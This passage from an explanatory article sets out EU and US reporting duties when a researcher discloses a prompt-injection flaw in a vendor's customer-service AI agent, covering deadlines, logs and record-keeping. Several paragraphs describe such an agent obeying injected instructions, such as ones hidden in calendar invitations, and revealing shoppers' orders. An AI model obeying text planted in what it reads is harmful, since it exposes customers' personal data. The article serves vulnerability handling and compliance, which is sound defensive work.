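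The AI Act adds no deadline here, because customer service isn't on its list of high-risk uses. The California and New York laws don't apply to Vendor X unless it also trains a frontier model. Even then, a leak of orders would not be a critical safety incident. If the retailer were a bank, it could face a shorter deadline under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the bank would have to report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

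Vendor X and Company C must send separate notices to different authorities, and the two notices should agree. The EU is considering a single entry point for notices, but for now someone at each company has to compare the drafts. As with McHire, their contract should specify how quickly the supplier must provide the facts.

### The same report without exploitation

If Vendor X's logs are complete and show that only the researcher used the flaw, none of the four Cyber Resilience Act duties in the table would apply. However severe a flaw is, the Act requires a report to the authorities only if there is evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The EU states in the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, that good-faith discoveries should not require notification. From December 2027, Vendor X would still have to fix the flaw without delay and publish information about it afterwards.

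The GDPR duties don't apply either, because the researcher used made-up records and a weakness alone is not a data breach. But if the researcher had opened even one real shopper's order, that would be unauthorised access to personal data, whatever the motive. Company C would then have to assess the risk to that shopper. It could reasonably decide not to notify the authority if it trusted the researcher and had written confirmation that the researcher's copy of the order no longer existed, but it would still have to record the breach.

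This gives vendors another reason to let researchers test with made-up data, as Company A does.

Incomplete logs are a harder problem because they can hide exploitation. Vendor X might find no evidence of it simply because it deletes its logs after seven days and the stranger came 11 days earlier. It would then have no duty to send an early warning, although the harm to shoppers would be the same. From December 2027, the Act partly addresses this by requiring products, where applicable, to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, but it sets no minimum period for keeping the records.

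An agent's logs can also be hard to interpret. An entry may show that the agent read a strange message and then revealed an order, but the sender could have been an attacker, another researcher or a confused shopper. Vendor X should look for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts with slightly different wording or requests for several people's orders. If the evidence remains unclear, the vendor can report voluntarily, as Addleshaw Goddard suggests.

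### Records as evidence

Because the EU's platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware, Vendor X needs its own proof that it met the 24-hour deadline. It should record when the report arrived, who assessed it, what the evidence showed at each stage and when someone decided that exploitation was reasonably certain. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to also record decisions not to report, with the reasons. Those records should be the most thorough, because an authority that learns of the flaw later will probably ask about those decisions first.

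The GDPR requires controllers to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report. Authorities can use these records to check compliance. For a breach involving an AI agent, the record should include the technical details requested on Company A's form and the results of the company's own test runs.

From December 2027, manufacturers' technical documentation under the Cyber Resilience Act must include their disclosure policy and evidence that they provide a contact address. Manufacturers must keep the documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years after the product goes on sale, or for the support period if that is longer. They must also document the vulnerabilities they learn of and any relevant information from outsiders.

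The same records can help with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's security and vulnerability-handling rules and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. This provision doesn't cover accuracy or discrimination. A regulator couldn't tell from a file of well-handled injection reports whether a hiring agent treats older applicants fairly.

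### Objections to early reporting

In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that the EU's proposed reporting rule would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They asked the EU to require reports only after a fix was available. The final Act protects good-faith research, as they had also asked, but keeps the early deadline. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) calls the resulting store of flaws both a powerful defensive tool and "an extraordinary target".

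The worry about leaks is reasonable because so many organizations can receive a report. A report about an agent sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national teams and ENISA. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%. If only the first national team and ENISA received it, the chance would be about 2%.

The rule covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using, so keeping them secret protects users less than it otherwise would. Early reports let national teams warn hospitals, banks and other likely targets while the manufacturer works on a fix. The early warning doesn't have to explain how the attack works, and the 72-hour notice only has to describe the attack's general nature.

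In exceptional cases, the first national team to receive a report can delay passing it on. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on the reporting rules. Acceptable reasons can include an ongoing coordinated disclosure or a fix that is nearly ready. In even rarer cases, ENISA at first receives only general information.

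These protections may work less well for AI agents, because a general description of a prompt injection can be almost enough to repeat it. For example, someone who learns that a certain agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations needs little else. Vendor X should describe the result of the attack and the affected function, leave out the prompt's wording and mark the report as sensitive. Unless it needs a CSIRT's help, it should also be slower to voluntarily report an unexploited flaw before a fix exists, because a leak could do more harm when no known attacker has the information yet.

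Companies also worry that a report to the authorities, or even a careful internal record, will become evidence against them. Under the Act, "the mere act of notification" doesn't increase the sender's liability, but the sender can still be liable for the flaw itself, for a slow repair or for failing to warn users. National teams must also give market surveillance authorities the information they need, so a notification could lead to an investigation. Addleshaw Goddard points out that the power to remove a product from the market may matter more than the fines.

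Staying silent about a reported flaw is usually riskier than notifying the authorities. The researcher has a copy of the report and can publish it or send it to a CSIRT, and failing to notify can itself bring the maximum fine under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. HTC and ASUS handled reports badly, which didn't keep the flaws secret, and the FTC used the poor handling against them.

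Most of these deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of a problem, so companies still have an incentive to know as little as possible. A company with no inbox for reports, short-lived logs and a slow triage team may never reach reasonable certainty, while a more careful competitor has to report within a day. The EU's requirements for a contact address, a disclosure policy and activity records should reduce that advantage, but manufacturers don't have to meet them until December 2027.
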